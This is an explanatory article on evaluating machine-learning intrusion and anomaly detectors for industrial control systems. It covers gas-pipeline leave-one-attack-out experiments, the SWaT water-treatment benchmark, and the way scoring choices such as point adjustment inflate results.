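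## A gas pipeline: three classifiers meet attacks they were not trained on

A detector's recall also depends on which attacks the test contains. Supervised detectors are usually tested on new examples of attack types in their training data, but an operator also needs to know how well they detect other types. In *A False Sense of Security?*, Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) examined this with three published detectors and recordings from a small gas pipeline. For one group of attacks, a random forest detected 97.8% of the packets when that group was in its training data and 2.2% when it was not.

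### The pipeline and the three detectors

The pipeline is a test rig, which *Contrastive-KAN* (2025) describes as an airtight pipe connected to a compressor, a pressure sensor and a relief valve. A controller keeps the pressure near a setpoint, the value requested by the operator. The devices communicate over Modbus, a common industrial protocol. A Modbus message includes a device address and a function code, a number that specifies the requested operation. Some messages also carry process values such as the pressure, so a detector can use both network fields and process data.

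The dataset contains 274,628 packets, of which about 22% belong to attacks. The attacks are of 35 types in seven categories.

| Category | What the attacker does | Attack types |
|---|---|---|
| Simple false readings | Reports false pressure values | 4 |
| Complex false readings | Reports false pressure values in more complex ways | 7 |
| State commands | Switches devices to a different state | 5 |
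| Parameter commands | Changes control settings, such as the setpoint | 12 |
| Function codes | Sends function codes that normal traffic does not use | 3 |
| Denial of service | Overloads a device with invalid messages | 1 |
| Reconnaissance | Scans for devices and their functions | 3 |

*Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers use this dataset more than any other to evaluate supervised industrial detectors. A problem with how they test on it therefore affects a good part of the literature.

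The three detectors were a random forest, a support vector machine and a bidirectional LSTM, which is a pair of long short-term memory networks, one reading a sequence forwards and the other backwards. Kus and colleagues chose these detectors because their code was public and other researchers had reproduced their scores. They had also hoped to include detectors from four other recent publications, but their requests received only one reply, a refusal. They then tried to rebuild those detectors from the published descriptions and could not reproduce the reported results.

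### Why a random split cannot answer the question

The usual evaluation shuffles all the packets, trains on 80% of them and tests on the rest. The pipeline data contain 60,048 attack packets, or about 1,700 for each of the 35 types. On average, then, a random split puts nearly 1,400 packets of each type into the training set and about 340 into the test set. A program that memorised the training attacks and learned nothing about gas pipelines could do very well. (Shuffling can also put nearly identical neighbouring packets on both sides of the split, which inflates scores further.)

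A high score on such a test is evidence that the detector will catch repeats of known attacks. Using the score to estimate performance in a real plant assumes that future attacks will resemble the recorded ones. Kus and colleagues consider that assumption reasonable in image recognition, but not in security.

### Leaving one attack out

In their first experiment, they divided the recordings into five equal parts. Each part served once as the test set while the other four formed the training set. They then removed every packet of one attack type from the training set and added those packets to the test set. After training the detector from scratch, they measured its recall on each attack type separately. Repeating this for all 35 types and five parts took 175 training runs per detector. They also repeated the procedure with whole categories, for example removing all twelve types of parameter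 command at once.

The table gives some of the results for whole categories.

| Detector | Category left out | Recall with the category in training | Recall without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Parameter commands | 97.8% | 2.2% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | State commands | 90.3% | 6.3% |
| Support vector machine | Reconnaissance | about 98% | 28.4% |
| Random forest | Function codes | about 100% | 100% |
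| Bidirectional LSTM | Function codes | about 100% | 99.9% |

Recall fell most on state-command, parameter-command and denial-of-service attacks, dropping from more than 90% to less than 30% on each for both the forest and the LSTM. Recall on the two kinds of false readings and on reconnaissance mostly fell by 16 to 52 percentage points. Two of the detectors, however, caught almost all function-code attacks without training on any.

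Removing one attack category from the training data had little effect on recall for the others. The largest change was a drop of nearly ten points in the LSTM's recall on state commands when the complex false readings were left out. The detectors seem to have learned most categories separately.

Removing a single attack type from the training data usually reduced detection less than removing its whole category, because a similar attack often remained. Many of the parameter attacks come in pairs that change the same setting, and detectors trained on one of the pair could often catch the other. One parameter attack with no such counterpart went undetected unless the detector had trained on it. A detector trained on examples of setpoint tampering may therefore still miss tampering with a different setting, even though an engineer would put both in the same category.

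### Why precision barely moved

Precision reflected almost none of this, rising slightly for the forest and the support vector machine and falling by at most 1.6 percentage points for the LSTM.

This is because a missed attack does not directly lower precision. One fifth of the pipeline data contains about 12,000 attack packets and 43,000 normal ones. The forest labelled 99.8% of the normal packets correctly, so it raised about 86 false alarms. If it caught every attack packet, its precision would be 12,000 / 12,086, or 99.3%. If it caught only half, its precision would still be 6,000 / 6,086, or 98.6%.

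Precision would have fallen sharply only if false alarms had multiplied, and there was no reason to expect that because the normal training data had not changed. Kus and colleagues explain the small improvements by suggesting that a detector with fewer kinds of attack to learn may separate attacks from normal traffic more easily. When they trained the forest on a single attack category, it labelled almost all normal packets correctly.

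### Where the support vector machine did better and worse

The support vector machine did at least nine percentage points worse than the other two detectors on each of three types of unseen attack: false readings, function codes and reconnaissance. It caught only 54.1% of the unseen function-code attacks. But it did 8 to 20 points better than the others on state commands, parameter commands and denial of service.

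Kus and colleagues suggest that detectors like the forest, which model known attacks very accurately, overfit them and miss other kinds of attack. That fits the categories where the support vector machine did better, but it does not explain why the forest was so good at detecting unseen function codes.

The way the two classifiers use their inputs may explain that part. A tree can split on the function code alone, and one well-placed cut-off is enough to label a packet an attack whatever its other fields contain. A support vector machine combines all the fields in a single score, so ordinary fields can outweigh a strange function code. The reconnaissance results partly support this explanation. One of the three scans uses unusual device addresses, and all three detectors caught it without having trained on it. The other two use unfamiliar function codes, and only the forest still caught them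 reliably.

The support vector machine may have done better on the other categories partly because it raises alarms more readily, which would also lead it to flag more unseen attacks. In later experiments on the same data, Wolsing and colleagues measured a precision of 0.885 and a recall of 0.924 for a support vector machine trained on all the attacks. These figures imply that it flagged about 3.4% of normal packets, many times more than the forest did. A greater tendency to raise alarms cannot alone explain the 20-point gap, but a fair comparison would set both detectors to the same false-positive rate.

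### False readings inside the normal range

Four of the attack types report simple false pressure values. The dataset's documentation describes three of them in the same words, as random values. Yet when Kus and colleagues left the second of these out of training, recall dropped sharply for all three detectors, whereas leaving out the first or third barely changed it.

They found the reason by inspecting the packets by hand. The first and third attacks report values far outside anything the pipeline could produce, such as 0 or 6.9 × 10³¹. The second mostly reports values that would be normal for this pipeline, such as 7.52. A detector trained only on extreme values can separate them from normal traffic by their magnitude. A tree, for instance, needs only a cut-off somewhere above the highest normal pressure, which leaves 7.52 on the normal side.

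An alarm with fixed limits would also catch a reading of 6.9 × 10³¹, so detecting such readings adds little to what a plant may already have. The in-range attack more closely resembles the water-tank attack in which the reported level sticks at 3 m. To recognise it, a detector has to compare the reading with something else, such as the compressor's activity or previous readings. Training on out-of-range values does not require it to learn that comparison.

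### Training on one attack alone

In the second experiment, Kus and colleagues did the reverse, keeping normal traffic and only one attack type or category in the training set and moving all other attacks to the test set. A detector that has learned what normal operation looks like should catch at least some of those other attacks, whichever type or category it trained on.

Recall was mostly low on attack categories that the classifiers had not been trained on, with two main exceptions. Training on one of the two categories of false readings helped detect the other. After training on the complex ones alone, the LSTM caught 76.6% of the simple ones. The same was true of function-code attacks and reconnaissance, with recall of up to 100%, though the effect was much weaker for the support vector machine. Attacks in both of these categories use function codes that never occur in normal traffic.

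The results for in-range false readings are harder to interpret. Kus and colleagues report that a forest trained on them also detected other false readings, and suggest that learning to spot bad values inside the normal range helps with values outside it, but not the other way round. But elsewhere in the paper they list the same attack among those that helped little in detecting others.

### Are these detectors signature matchers?

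Conventional security software often relies on signatures, fixed patterns that identify known attacks. Machine learning is supposed to recognise any departure from normal behaviour, but Kus and colleagues conclude that their three detectors instead learn signatures of the attacks in their training data.

The forest's results on complex false readings support them. It caught 55.8% of these attacks when its training data included every other attack category, and 55.0% when the only attacks in its training data were simple false readings. The other five categories added less than one percentage point, so nearly all of the forest's ability to detect the unseen category came from training on the most similar one.

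The function codes look like a counterexample, because a fixed signature would not match a code that was absent from the training data. Kus and colleagues accept that the detectors learn normal behaviour "to some extent". But the second experiment suggests that the forest learned to use the function code only when it was trained on an attack with an abnormal one. All training sets contained normal traffic, and therefore the full list of normal function codes. If that were enough to make other codes suspicious, a forest trained on, say, false pressure readings should also have caught the function-code attacks. The forest caught them reliably only when its training data included reconnaissance, which also uses abnormal codes.

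These detectors can generalise from one attack to another if both differ from normal traffic in the same field and the same direction, so calling them signature matchers is slightly too harsh. This is still much less than anomaly detection is meant to do, and it works best on attacks that a simple rule would catch, such as those with an unused function code or an impossible pressure.

Wolsing and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by varying the number of attack examples. They kept all the normal training data and increased the number of attack packets from one to all 48,000 or so. The forest's recall was about 0.44 with 5,000 attack packets and rose almost linearly to 0.987 with the full set. Precision stayed nearly flat here too. The forest needed only about three examples to learn an attack with an unused function code, but for an attack that altered sensor readings, its recall was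 still rising after hundreds. Wolsing and colleagues read the linear rise as a sign of overfitting, since a detector that had learned what makes a reading false should need fewer and fewer new examples.

### Later tests on industrial data

Studies from 2025 and 2026 partly confirm the result, although they test it less systematically. In the closest study, *Detecting Zero-Day Attacks in Digital Substations via In-Context Learning*, Manzoor, Khattar and colleagues (2025) used a dataset of messages between protective devices in electrical substations. They trained detectors on normal traffic and five attack types, then tested them on four others. The table gives recall for the unseen attacks and, in the last row, the share of normal packets labelled correctly.

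| | Decision tree | Random forest | LSTM | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message flood | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Imitation of a fault | 100% | 85.9% | 100% | 40.0% |
| Imitation of normal operation | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 80.4% |
| Random replay of messages | 100% | 99.3% | 100% | 28.8% |
| Normal packets | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93.2% |

The first three detectors did much better overall than one might expect from the pipeline results, catching three of the four unseen attacks almost completely. One of the unseen attacks was a replay attack, and the training data contained another kind of replay. But the same three detectors missed almost every packet of the attack that imitates normal operation, much as the pipeline detectors missed pressure values in the normal range. The convolutional network caught most of those packets but raised false alarms on nearly 7% of normal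 traffic.

Manzoor and colleagues also built a detector that did better. It is a transformer, the type of neural network used in large language models, and it judges each packet using the ten before it and provisional labels from weaker classifiers. To make its training data more varied, they blended the five known attacks into hundreds of artificial ones. The detector caught 85.8% of the packets that imitated normal operation when the preceding packets were all normal, and 94.9% when they included several from the same attack. It raised no false alarms on normal packets. This is good evidence that the failure is not inherent in supervised learning. However, the team chose some settings, including the number of artificial attacks, by comparing results on the same four "unseen" attacks, so the detector might do worse on a fifth.

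*Clustering-Enhanced Domain Adaptation for Cross-Domain Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems* provides a weaker test. It trained detectors on one attack in a gas system and tested them on a different attack in a water-tank system, and vice versa. Across four tasks, a random forest was 45% to 49% accurate and a support vector machine 49% to 52%, with F1 scores between 0.09 and 0.42. The paper presents this as a failure on unknown attacks, but the plant changed along with the attack. A detector trained on gas pressures might do just as badly on a water tank if the attack were the same.

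*Cyber security of OT networks* (2025), a survey of industrial network security, treats it as settled that supervised classifiers do well on familiar data and worse on traffic patterns absent from training. The experiments support a more specific claim, that classifiers easily detect some unseen attacks and hardly detect others. The average result gives little indication of which attacks they will miss. Kus and colleagues left each attack out of training in turn, but neither of the two later experiments does this.

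### The same test on ordinary computer networks

Leave-one-attack-out tests are more common on ordinary computer networks. Their results do not transfer directly to pipelines or substations, but they cover newer classifiers and keep the false-positive rate fixed. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, tested four detectors on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used dataset of office-style network traffic. The study left each of six attack families out of training in turn and set every detector's threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. All four detectors had a recall of about 100% on known attacks. The next table gives their average recall on the left-out family over five runs.

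| Family left out | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Distributed denial of service | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Port scans | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Botnet traffic | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
| Web attacks | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |
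| Average | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |

As on the pipeline, unseen attacks were easier to catch when they resembled attacks in the training data. Distributed denial of service, a flood from many computers at once, was the only family that every detector caught, and Zaro suggests that it resembles the ordinary denial-of-service attacks that were still in the training data. The results also depended on chance. The random forest caught 81% to 85% of unseen port scans in two runs but only 23% to 26% in the other three. The runs differed in which samples were used for training and in the algorithm's random choices, so a single run could have suggested either that the random forest catches most unseen port scans or that it misses most of them.

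The figures for botnet traffic are especially uncertain because the test had only 221 samples per run. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) left botnet traffic and one other CIC-IDS2017 attack family out of training, and its random forest detected none of the 159 samples, compared with Zaro's 94% for botnets. The forest's AUC on these attacks was 0.431, which is below chance, so a different threshold probably doesn't fully explain the gap. Its F1, averaged over classes in proportion to their size, still exceeded 0.97 because 99.9% of the test data were normal.

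Overall scores can also hide a failure on unseen attacks when most of the attacks in the test are known ones. In *A Comprehensive Study of Supervised Machine Learning Models for Zero-Day Attack Detection*, Lotfi and Lotfi (2025) used another set of ordinary network traffic. They kept four rare attack types out of training, then mixed them with known attacks for testing. By their figures, the unseen types made up about one ninth of the attack samples in the test, so a detector that caught every known attack and no unseen ones would still have had a recall of about 89%.

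Conversely, errors in the data can make a detector look worse at generalising than it is. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* held out whole attack campaigns from CIC-IDS2017, and the best F1 for separating attacks from normal traffic dropped from 0.997 under a random split to 0.596. On a corrected version of the same recordings, the held-out F1 was 0.949. This test was easier than Zaro's because the held-out campaigns were not always new attack types. Still, the higher score on the corrected data suggests that much of the original drop came from wrong labels and badly separated connections.

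Zaro also tried two detectors trained only on normal traffic, and both missed most attacks at the same 1% false-positive rate. An autoencoder caught 4.6% of attack samples, averaged over the six families, and an isolation forest, which scores a sample by how quickly random splits separate it from the rest, caught 10.5%. Their AUCs were about 0.9, but few attacks scored above the threshold that 1% of normal traffic exceeded. Industrial traffic is more regular, as Kus and colleagues point out, so a normal-only detector should do better there.

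## A water-treatment plant: good overall scores and attacks missed entirely

Researchers usually test normal-only detectors for industrial processes on the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a small working plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Some detectors have reached F1 scores above 0.8 on its data while completely missing a third or more of the attacks.

### Eleven days of data

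*Enhanced Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems aided by Machine Learning* (Berge and Li, 2024) describes SWaT, which opened in 2015 and covers about 90 square metres. The plant purifies five gallons (19 litres) of water a minute in six stages, including chemical dosing, ultrafiltration and reverse osmosis. Each stage has its own programmable logic controller, and a server records all 25 sensors and 26 actuators once a second.

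In December 2015, researchers recorded seven days of normal operation and then four days during which they attacked the plant. They altered messages on the control network, so that controllers received false readings or pumps and valves received false commands. The documentation numbers the attacks up to 41, but five had no physical effect, so most studies count 36. Of these, 26 targeted a single point in a single stage. The attack recording has 449,919 rows, one per second. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) counts 54,621 of them (12.1%) as belonging to attacks.

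*Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes SWaT as one of the most widely used benchmarks in industrial security. The data come from real pumps and tanks, and every attack has a recorded start and end time. Detectors can be trained on a week of normal operation and tested on the days with attacks. New detectors can also be compared with the many scores already published.

### Two detectors with an F1 of 0.8

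An early study covered only ten attacks and the first of the plant's six stages. In *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning*, Inoue, Yamagata and colleagues (2017) trained two detectors on normal data only and tested them on the whole plant and all 36 attacks.

One was a deep neural network with a long short-term memory layer. From the preceding rows it predicts a probability for each position that an actuator could take in the next second, and a bell curve for each sensor reading. The score of the row that actually arrives is

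score = −Σ log q(actuator position) − Σ log r(sensor reading)

where q and r are the predicted probabilities and probability densities. An unlikely row gets a high score. The other detector was a one-class support vector machine that judged windows of four seconds.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 0.983 | 0.678 | 0.803 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.925 | 0.699 | 0.796 |

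The network's scores were calculated over rows and the support vector machine's over windows, so the small difference in F1 means little, but the difference in precision is more informative. The support vector machine tended to raise an alarm whenever a reading changed abruptly, even in normal operation, and flagged about 0.8% of normal windows. At one new window per second, that is nearly 700 a day, although neighbouring windows would merge into fewer alarms.

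Both scores are optimistic, because Inoue and colleagues tuned the detectors on the attack recording. They chose the network's threshold to give the best F1 there and tried 4,204 random settings of the support vector machine. Results on a held-out day of normal data suggested stopping the network's training after about 13 passes through the data, but they finally used a version trained for 58 passes, which did much better on the attacks. The support vector machine also needed the test data to be rescaled by the test data's own mean and spread, which a running plant could not know until the four days of data had been collected. With the mean and spread of the training data, its F1 dropped from almost 0.8 to between 0.2 and 0.3.

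The network usually detected when a sensor reported a constant abnormal value. Despite its recurrent layer, it missed readings that drifted slowly, and it missed most manipulations of pumps and valves. More surprisingly, it had zero recall on two attacks in which a reported tank level rose above its highest alarm limit. The support vector machine flagged about 90% of the windows in both, and a fixed-limit alarm would have caught them too.

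### From 23 missed attacks to 12

Inoue and colleagues had published the recall for each attack separately. Kravchik and Shabtai (2018), in *Detecting Cyberattacks in Industrial Control Systems Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, pointed out what those figures meant: the network with an F1 of 0.8 had zero recall on 23 of the 36 attacks. (The support vector machine had zero recall on 16.)

Kravchik and Shabtai proposed convolutional networks that predict the next reading of each sensor and actuator. For each one, they measured how unusual the prediction error was:

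z = | |y − ŷ| − μ | / σ

Here y is the reported value, ŷ the prediction, and μ and σ the mean and standard deviation of the error. The detector raises an alarm when the largest z stays above a threshold for a minimum time, which ranged from 50 to 300 seconds. The wait prevents alarms from the brief jumps that occur whenever a pump switches on or off.

They also changed the scoring to allow for the time the plant needs to recover. An attack counted as detected if an alarm overlapped with it or with a fixed period after it. While a tank refills after an attack, the process is still abnormal but the rows are already labelled "normal", so scoring by row counts a justified alarm as a false one.

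| Convolutional detector | Scored by | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for the plant | Row | 0.95 | 0.656 | 0.766 |
| One model for the plant | Attack | 0.95 | 0.787 | 0.861 |
| One model per stage | Row | 0.867 | 0.854 | 0.860 |
| One model per stage | Attack | 1.00 | 0.853 | 0.920 |

The new scoring alone raised the single model's F1 by almost 0.1, and using one model per stage also helped. Only four of the 36 attacks consistently went undetected, so the paper's main result is 32 attacks detected. The recall of 0.853 in the table is a separate count. According to the dataset's description, those four attacks had failed to affect the plant as planned, so there may have been little to detect. But Kravchik and Shabtai, too, chose the threshold and waiting time that gave the best F1 on the attacks.

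*MADICS* (Perales Gómez, Fernández Maimó and colleagues, 2020) sets out a step-by-step method for building such detectors and tests it on SWaT with a long short-term memory network. The threshold was the highest score on held-out normal data, so setting it required no attack labels. Precision was 0.984, recall 0.750 and F1 0.851, with a false-positive rate of about 0.2%. The detector missed 12 of the 36 attacks entirely.

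Perales Gómez and colleagues report a better count, 23 of 28, after excluding eight attacks. Recall on one of the 23 was only 1%. Four of the excluded attacks altered chemical sensors, and the team left them out because, they say, faults in the experiment kept them from disturbing the rest of the plant. But their detector, MADICS, did not use those sensors, which the team had removed because their values differed too much between the training and test recordings. Inoue's network did use them and flagged more than 70% of the rows in three of the four attacks. Removing a drifting sensor sensibly avoids false alarms, but it leaves the detector blind to attacks on that sensor, and those attacks should be included in the count.

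### Ten hours of one attack

MADICS missed about half as many attacks as Inoue's network, but its recall was only seven percentage points higher. Recall here is the share of attack rows detected, so longer attacks count for more. Kravchik and Shabtai give 100 seconds for the shortest attack and 1,689 seconds for the second longest. The longest, which stopped a pump in the filtration stage, lasted 35,899 seconds, or almost ten hours, and accounts for 66% of all attack rows.

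Inoue's network flagged 93.6% of that attack, and those detections account for 0.615 of its overall recall of 0.678. Its recall on the other 35 attacks combined was only about 18%. If it had missed all 35, its F1 would still have been about 0.76.

In an invented example, a recording contains 90,000 normal rows, one attack of 9,000 rows and ten attacks of 100 rows each. Three detectors each flag 500 normal rows by mistake. Detector A flags every row of the long attack but misses the short ones entirely. Detector B flags every row of the short attacks but misses the long one entirely. Detector C flags one row in each of the eleven attacks.

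| Detector | Attacks with an alarm | Recall by row | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 11 | 90% | 95% | 0.92 |
| B | 10 of 11 | 10% | 67% | 0.17 |
| C | 11 of 11 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.002 |

An operator would probably prefer B to A, unless the long attack was the dangerous one. But scoring every row separately gives A more than five times B's score. It also gives C a score close to zero, even though C warned of every attack. However, an operator might not have noticed C's eleven one-second alarms among 500 false ones.

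### One alarm and full credit

Researchers who study anomalies in time series often use a correction called point adjustment. If a detector flags at least one row of an attack, they count every row of that attack as flagged. They leave false alarms unchanged. The idea is reasonable, since one alert may be enough for an operator to step in.

In the invented example, detectors A and B keep their scores because they flagged each attack either completely or not at all. Detector C now gets credit for all 10,000 attack rows. Its precision rises to 95% and its F1 to 0.98, the highest of the three.

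C at least found something in every attack, but a detector can do well under point adjustment without reading the data. If it flags each row at random with probability p, the chance that it hits an attack of L rows is

1 − (1 − p)^L

On SWaT, a program that flagged one random second an hour on average would be almost certain to hit the ten-hour attack, and that single hit would count two thirds of all attack rows as detected. It would have about a 14% chance of hitting a typical shorter attack, which lasts about nine minutes. It would flag only about 110 of the 395,000 normal rows. Its adjusted F1 would be about 0.83, higher than the unadjusted scores of both detectors in the 2017 study.

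Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, did the experiment with random scores, choosing the threshold that gave the best result. They compared the results with published or reproduced scores for seven detectors. Some of the SWaT results are below.

| Detector | F1 with point adjustment | F1 without |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.969 | 0.216 |
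| GDN | 0.935 | 0.81 |
| THOC | 0.880 | 0.612 |
| OmniAnomaly | 0.866 | 0.782 |
| USAD | 0.846 | 0.791 |
| Untrained network | 0.869 | 0.789 |
| Size of the readings | 0.873 | 0.781 |

Random scores beat all seven published detectors with point adjustment, but get an F1 of only 0.216 without it, the same as flagging every row. The adjusted scores also don't rank the detectors correctly, since adjusted and unadjusted F1 on SWaT had a correlation of −0.59 across the methods for which papers had reported both.

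The last two rows of the table are in some ways more worrying, because neither detector was trained. One is a neural network with random weights, and the other scores a window by how large its readings are. Without point adjustment, only GDN and USAD did better than both, and USAD by just 0.002. A detector can therefore get a good part of the way to an F1 near 0.8 on SWaT without learning anything.

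Kim and colleagues kept a weaker form of the correction, because some rows labelled as attacks look normal and a detector should not have to flag all of them. Their version, PA%K, gives full credit for an attack only if the detector flags more than K% of it. When results were averaged over all values of K, a trained network scored 0.88 on SWaT and a detector that assigned random scores got 0.41. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), a survey of such measures, describes other fixes. One gives credit only if the alarm comes within a set time after the attack begins, and another gives credit only for the rows that follow the first alarm.

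Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested whether random detectors could also score well on the replacement measures. SWaT was not among the datasets, but the result matters for anyone who tunes on a test set. On 250 series with one anomaly each, a single random run seldom came close to the best real detector, but the best of 41 random runs often did on some measures. For AUC, the share of series on which random scores reached 90% of the best detector's result rose from 4% with a single run to 60% with the best of 41. For "affiliation F1", which gives credit for alarms near an anomaly, it rose from 11% to 98%. For PA%K and measures based on precision and recall, it stayed at or below 14%.

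### Counting attacks and timing alarms

A simpler alternative is episode recall, the share of attacks that trigger at least one alarm. It gives a ten-hour attack and a two-minute attack the same weight. On SWaT, Inoue's network would score 13 out of 36, which reflects the attacks it missed entirely far better than its recall of 0.678 does.

Episode recall is as easy to inflate as point-adjusted scores if researchers don't count false alarms. A program that flags one random second a minute would hit nearly every attack on SWaT, but it would also raise 1,440 alarms a day. Episode recall also has no natural false-positive rate to go with it because, as Kravchik and Shabtai note, nobody can say how many "non-attacks" a recording contains. False alarms per day are a workable substitute, provided researchers state how they merge neighbouring alarms.

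The small number of attacks is another weakness. With 36 attacks, detecting one more or one fewer changes episode recall by almost three percentage points, and Kravchik and Shabtai's results varied between runs of the same network for this reason. Studies also count the attacks differently. Perales Gómez and colleagues reduced the number to 28, while *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) groups neighbouring attack rows into 35 segments.

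Episode recall also treats an alarm in the last second of an attack the same as one in the first. Detection delay, the time from the start of an attack to the first alarm, measures that difference. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) criticises point-adjusted scores for ignoring it. But a missed attack has no delay, so the average can improve when a detector gets worse. In the invented example, a detector might catch the ten short attacks after 10 seconds each and the long one after 5,000 seconds, for an average of 464 seconds. If it missed the long attack, the average would fall to 10 seconds.

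A short detection delay may also be luck, if a false alarm happens to occur at the start of an attack. In other cases, the delay may be counted from too early a point, before the attack shows in the sensor readings. For example, a false command to a pump that is already running has no visible effect on the readings at first.

*Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs* (2026) reports both measures. Its detector, which combines a simulation of the plant with a language model, caught four out of four SWaT scenarios, each within one window of the start. An isolation forest caught one. The difference is clear, but with only four scenarios, each attack changes the detection rate by 25 percentage points.

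### Detectors on the running plant

Most of these results come from the 2015 recordings, but the team that runs experiments on SWaT has also connected detectors to the plant itself. Ahmed, Raman and Mathur (2020), in *Challenges in Machine Learning based approaches for Real-Time Anomaly Detection*, suggest that a city-scale plant would need a detection rate of at least 99% and less than one false alarm in six months. These figures are their own judgement, and they note that no accepted standard exists.

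The SWaT recordings cannot show that a detector meets it. The attack recording has only about four and a half days of normal rows, so even a detector that raised no false alarms in those rows could plausibly raise more than a hundred in six months.

In a longer account, Raman, Ahmed and Mathur (2021), in *Machine learning for intrusion detection in industrial control systems*, describe what happened with different kinds of detector. A supervised neural network detected more than 99.9% of known attacks without a false alarm but missed new ones, much like the gas-pipeline detectors. Normal-only detectors could find new attacks but raised too many false alarms:

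| Normal-only detector | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | 64% |
| One-class support vector machine | 56% |
| Isolation forest | 49% |
| Nearest neighbours | 35% |

The one-class support vector machine therefore had a precision of about 44%, compared with 92.5% in the 2017 study. Some of the gap probably comes from the 2017 study's extensive tuning on the attack recording, but the two experiments also differ in other ways.

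Forecasting each sensor separately worked better. Raman and colleagues predicted each flow and level reading from its own past and added up the residuals over time, so that small errors in one direction would eventually trigger an alarm. This method caught 99.9% of anomalies in those sensors without false alarms. But each model covers only one sensor, and Raman and colleagues found that such detectors fail on stealthy attacks because they don't account for how the components interact.

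Normal operation also changed after 2015. In the original recordings, the level in one tank stayed between 800 and 1,000 mm. During an event in 2020, it ranged from 250 to 1,000 mm. AICrit, a detector trained on the 2015 data, raised alarms even though the new levels were acceptable. An inlet valve had also aged. It took 7 to 9 seconds to open or close in 2015 and 12 to 15 seconds five years later, which caused more false alarms.

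Ahmed and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model predicted a pH sensor's readings accurately on the training data but failed on the live plant because the incoming water had a different pH. Some backup pumps hardly ran during the normal week, so a detector may treat their first use as an attack. The server also caused trouble because under load it delivered readings at irregular intervals, while the detectors had learned from evenly spaced ones.

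Some of these problems have simple fixes. Raman and colleagues made their detectors wait until a discrepancy had lasted for a set time, and they filtered out invalid data packets before they reached the detector. To handle changes in the plant, they recommend retraining the detectors at regular intervals and whenever new data differ clearly from the old. But someone who can alter the new data can use retraining to influence what the detector accepts as normal.

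They also argue for reporting detection delay. In their live tests, the method that added up residuals was the fastest of four and could detect attacks less than nine seconds after launch. For a tank that takes hours to overflow, an operator would gladly accept slower detection in exchange for fewer false alarms.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

It is still unclear which detector works best on SWaT, even with newer architectures, partly because studies divide and score the data differently. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* attributes the same uncertainty across the whole field to flawed evaluation.

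Gümüş, Erten and Aydilek (2026) compared five deep networks in *Detection of Cyber Attacks in Critical Infrastructure Systems Using Deep Learning Approaches*. They split the data chronologically into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, and used windows of 20 time steps.

| Network | Accuracy | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional autoencoder | 94.4% | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Graph and convolutional network | 94.0% | 0.36 | 0.67 |
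| Convolutional network | 93.9% | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Graph network with convolutions over time | 93.4% | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Convolutional and recurrent network | 92.0% | 0.32 | 0.80 |

All five networks scored well on accuracy but poorly on F1. The convolutional autoencoder had the best F1. The network with the lowest accuracy had the highest AUC, so a better threshold might have helped it more than the others.

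The ten-hour attack takes up 8% of the attack recording, so a test set made of one continuous stretch can contain all of it or none. Without it, the test set loses two thirds of its attack rows, and even the 2017 detectors caught most of those rows. Lower scores on such a test therefore don't show that these networks are worse than the ones from 2017. The chronological split is still the better choice because it resembles actual use, in which a detector is trained on past data and applied to new data.

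*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models* uses two different splits. For detectors that classify single rows, it divides the rows 70/15/15 so that each part has the same share of attacks, and trains only on normal rows. For a recurrent autoencoder, it keeps the rows in order and classifies overlapping windows, counting a window as an attack if any row in it is. The paper warns that the two sets of results are not directly comparable. As with the gas-pipeline packets, shuffling the rows for the first split puts near-identical neighbours in both the training and test data, so the test is a poor guide to the false alarms that come with a new tank range, an older valve or the shift in normal residuals that Shi and colleagues found on SWaT.

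*PhaseNet++* (2026) avoids two common problems by setting its threshold without attack labels, at the 99th percentile of validation scores, and by not applying point adjustment. However, attacks make up 21% of its test set (546 attack windows and 2,080 held-out normal windows), compared with 12% of the rows in the original attack recording. A detector with 70% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have 91% precision at the original share and 95% on this test set.

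Other choices affect which attacks a detector can catch. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* keeps one row every five seconds and, like MADICS, leaves out the chemical sensors, because their baseline shifted by up to 18 standard deviations between recordings. Point adjustment is also still in use. *SRLR* (2025), which recovers the rules of a plant's controllers from data and uses them to detect attacks, reports scores with and without adjustment, so readers can at least see how much difference it makes.

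## A chemical-process simulator and a real sodium plant at the same alarm limit

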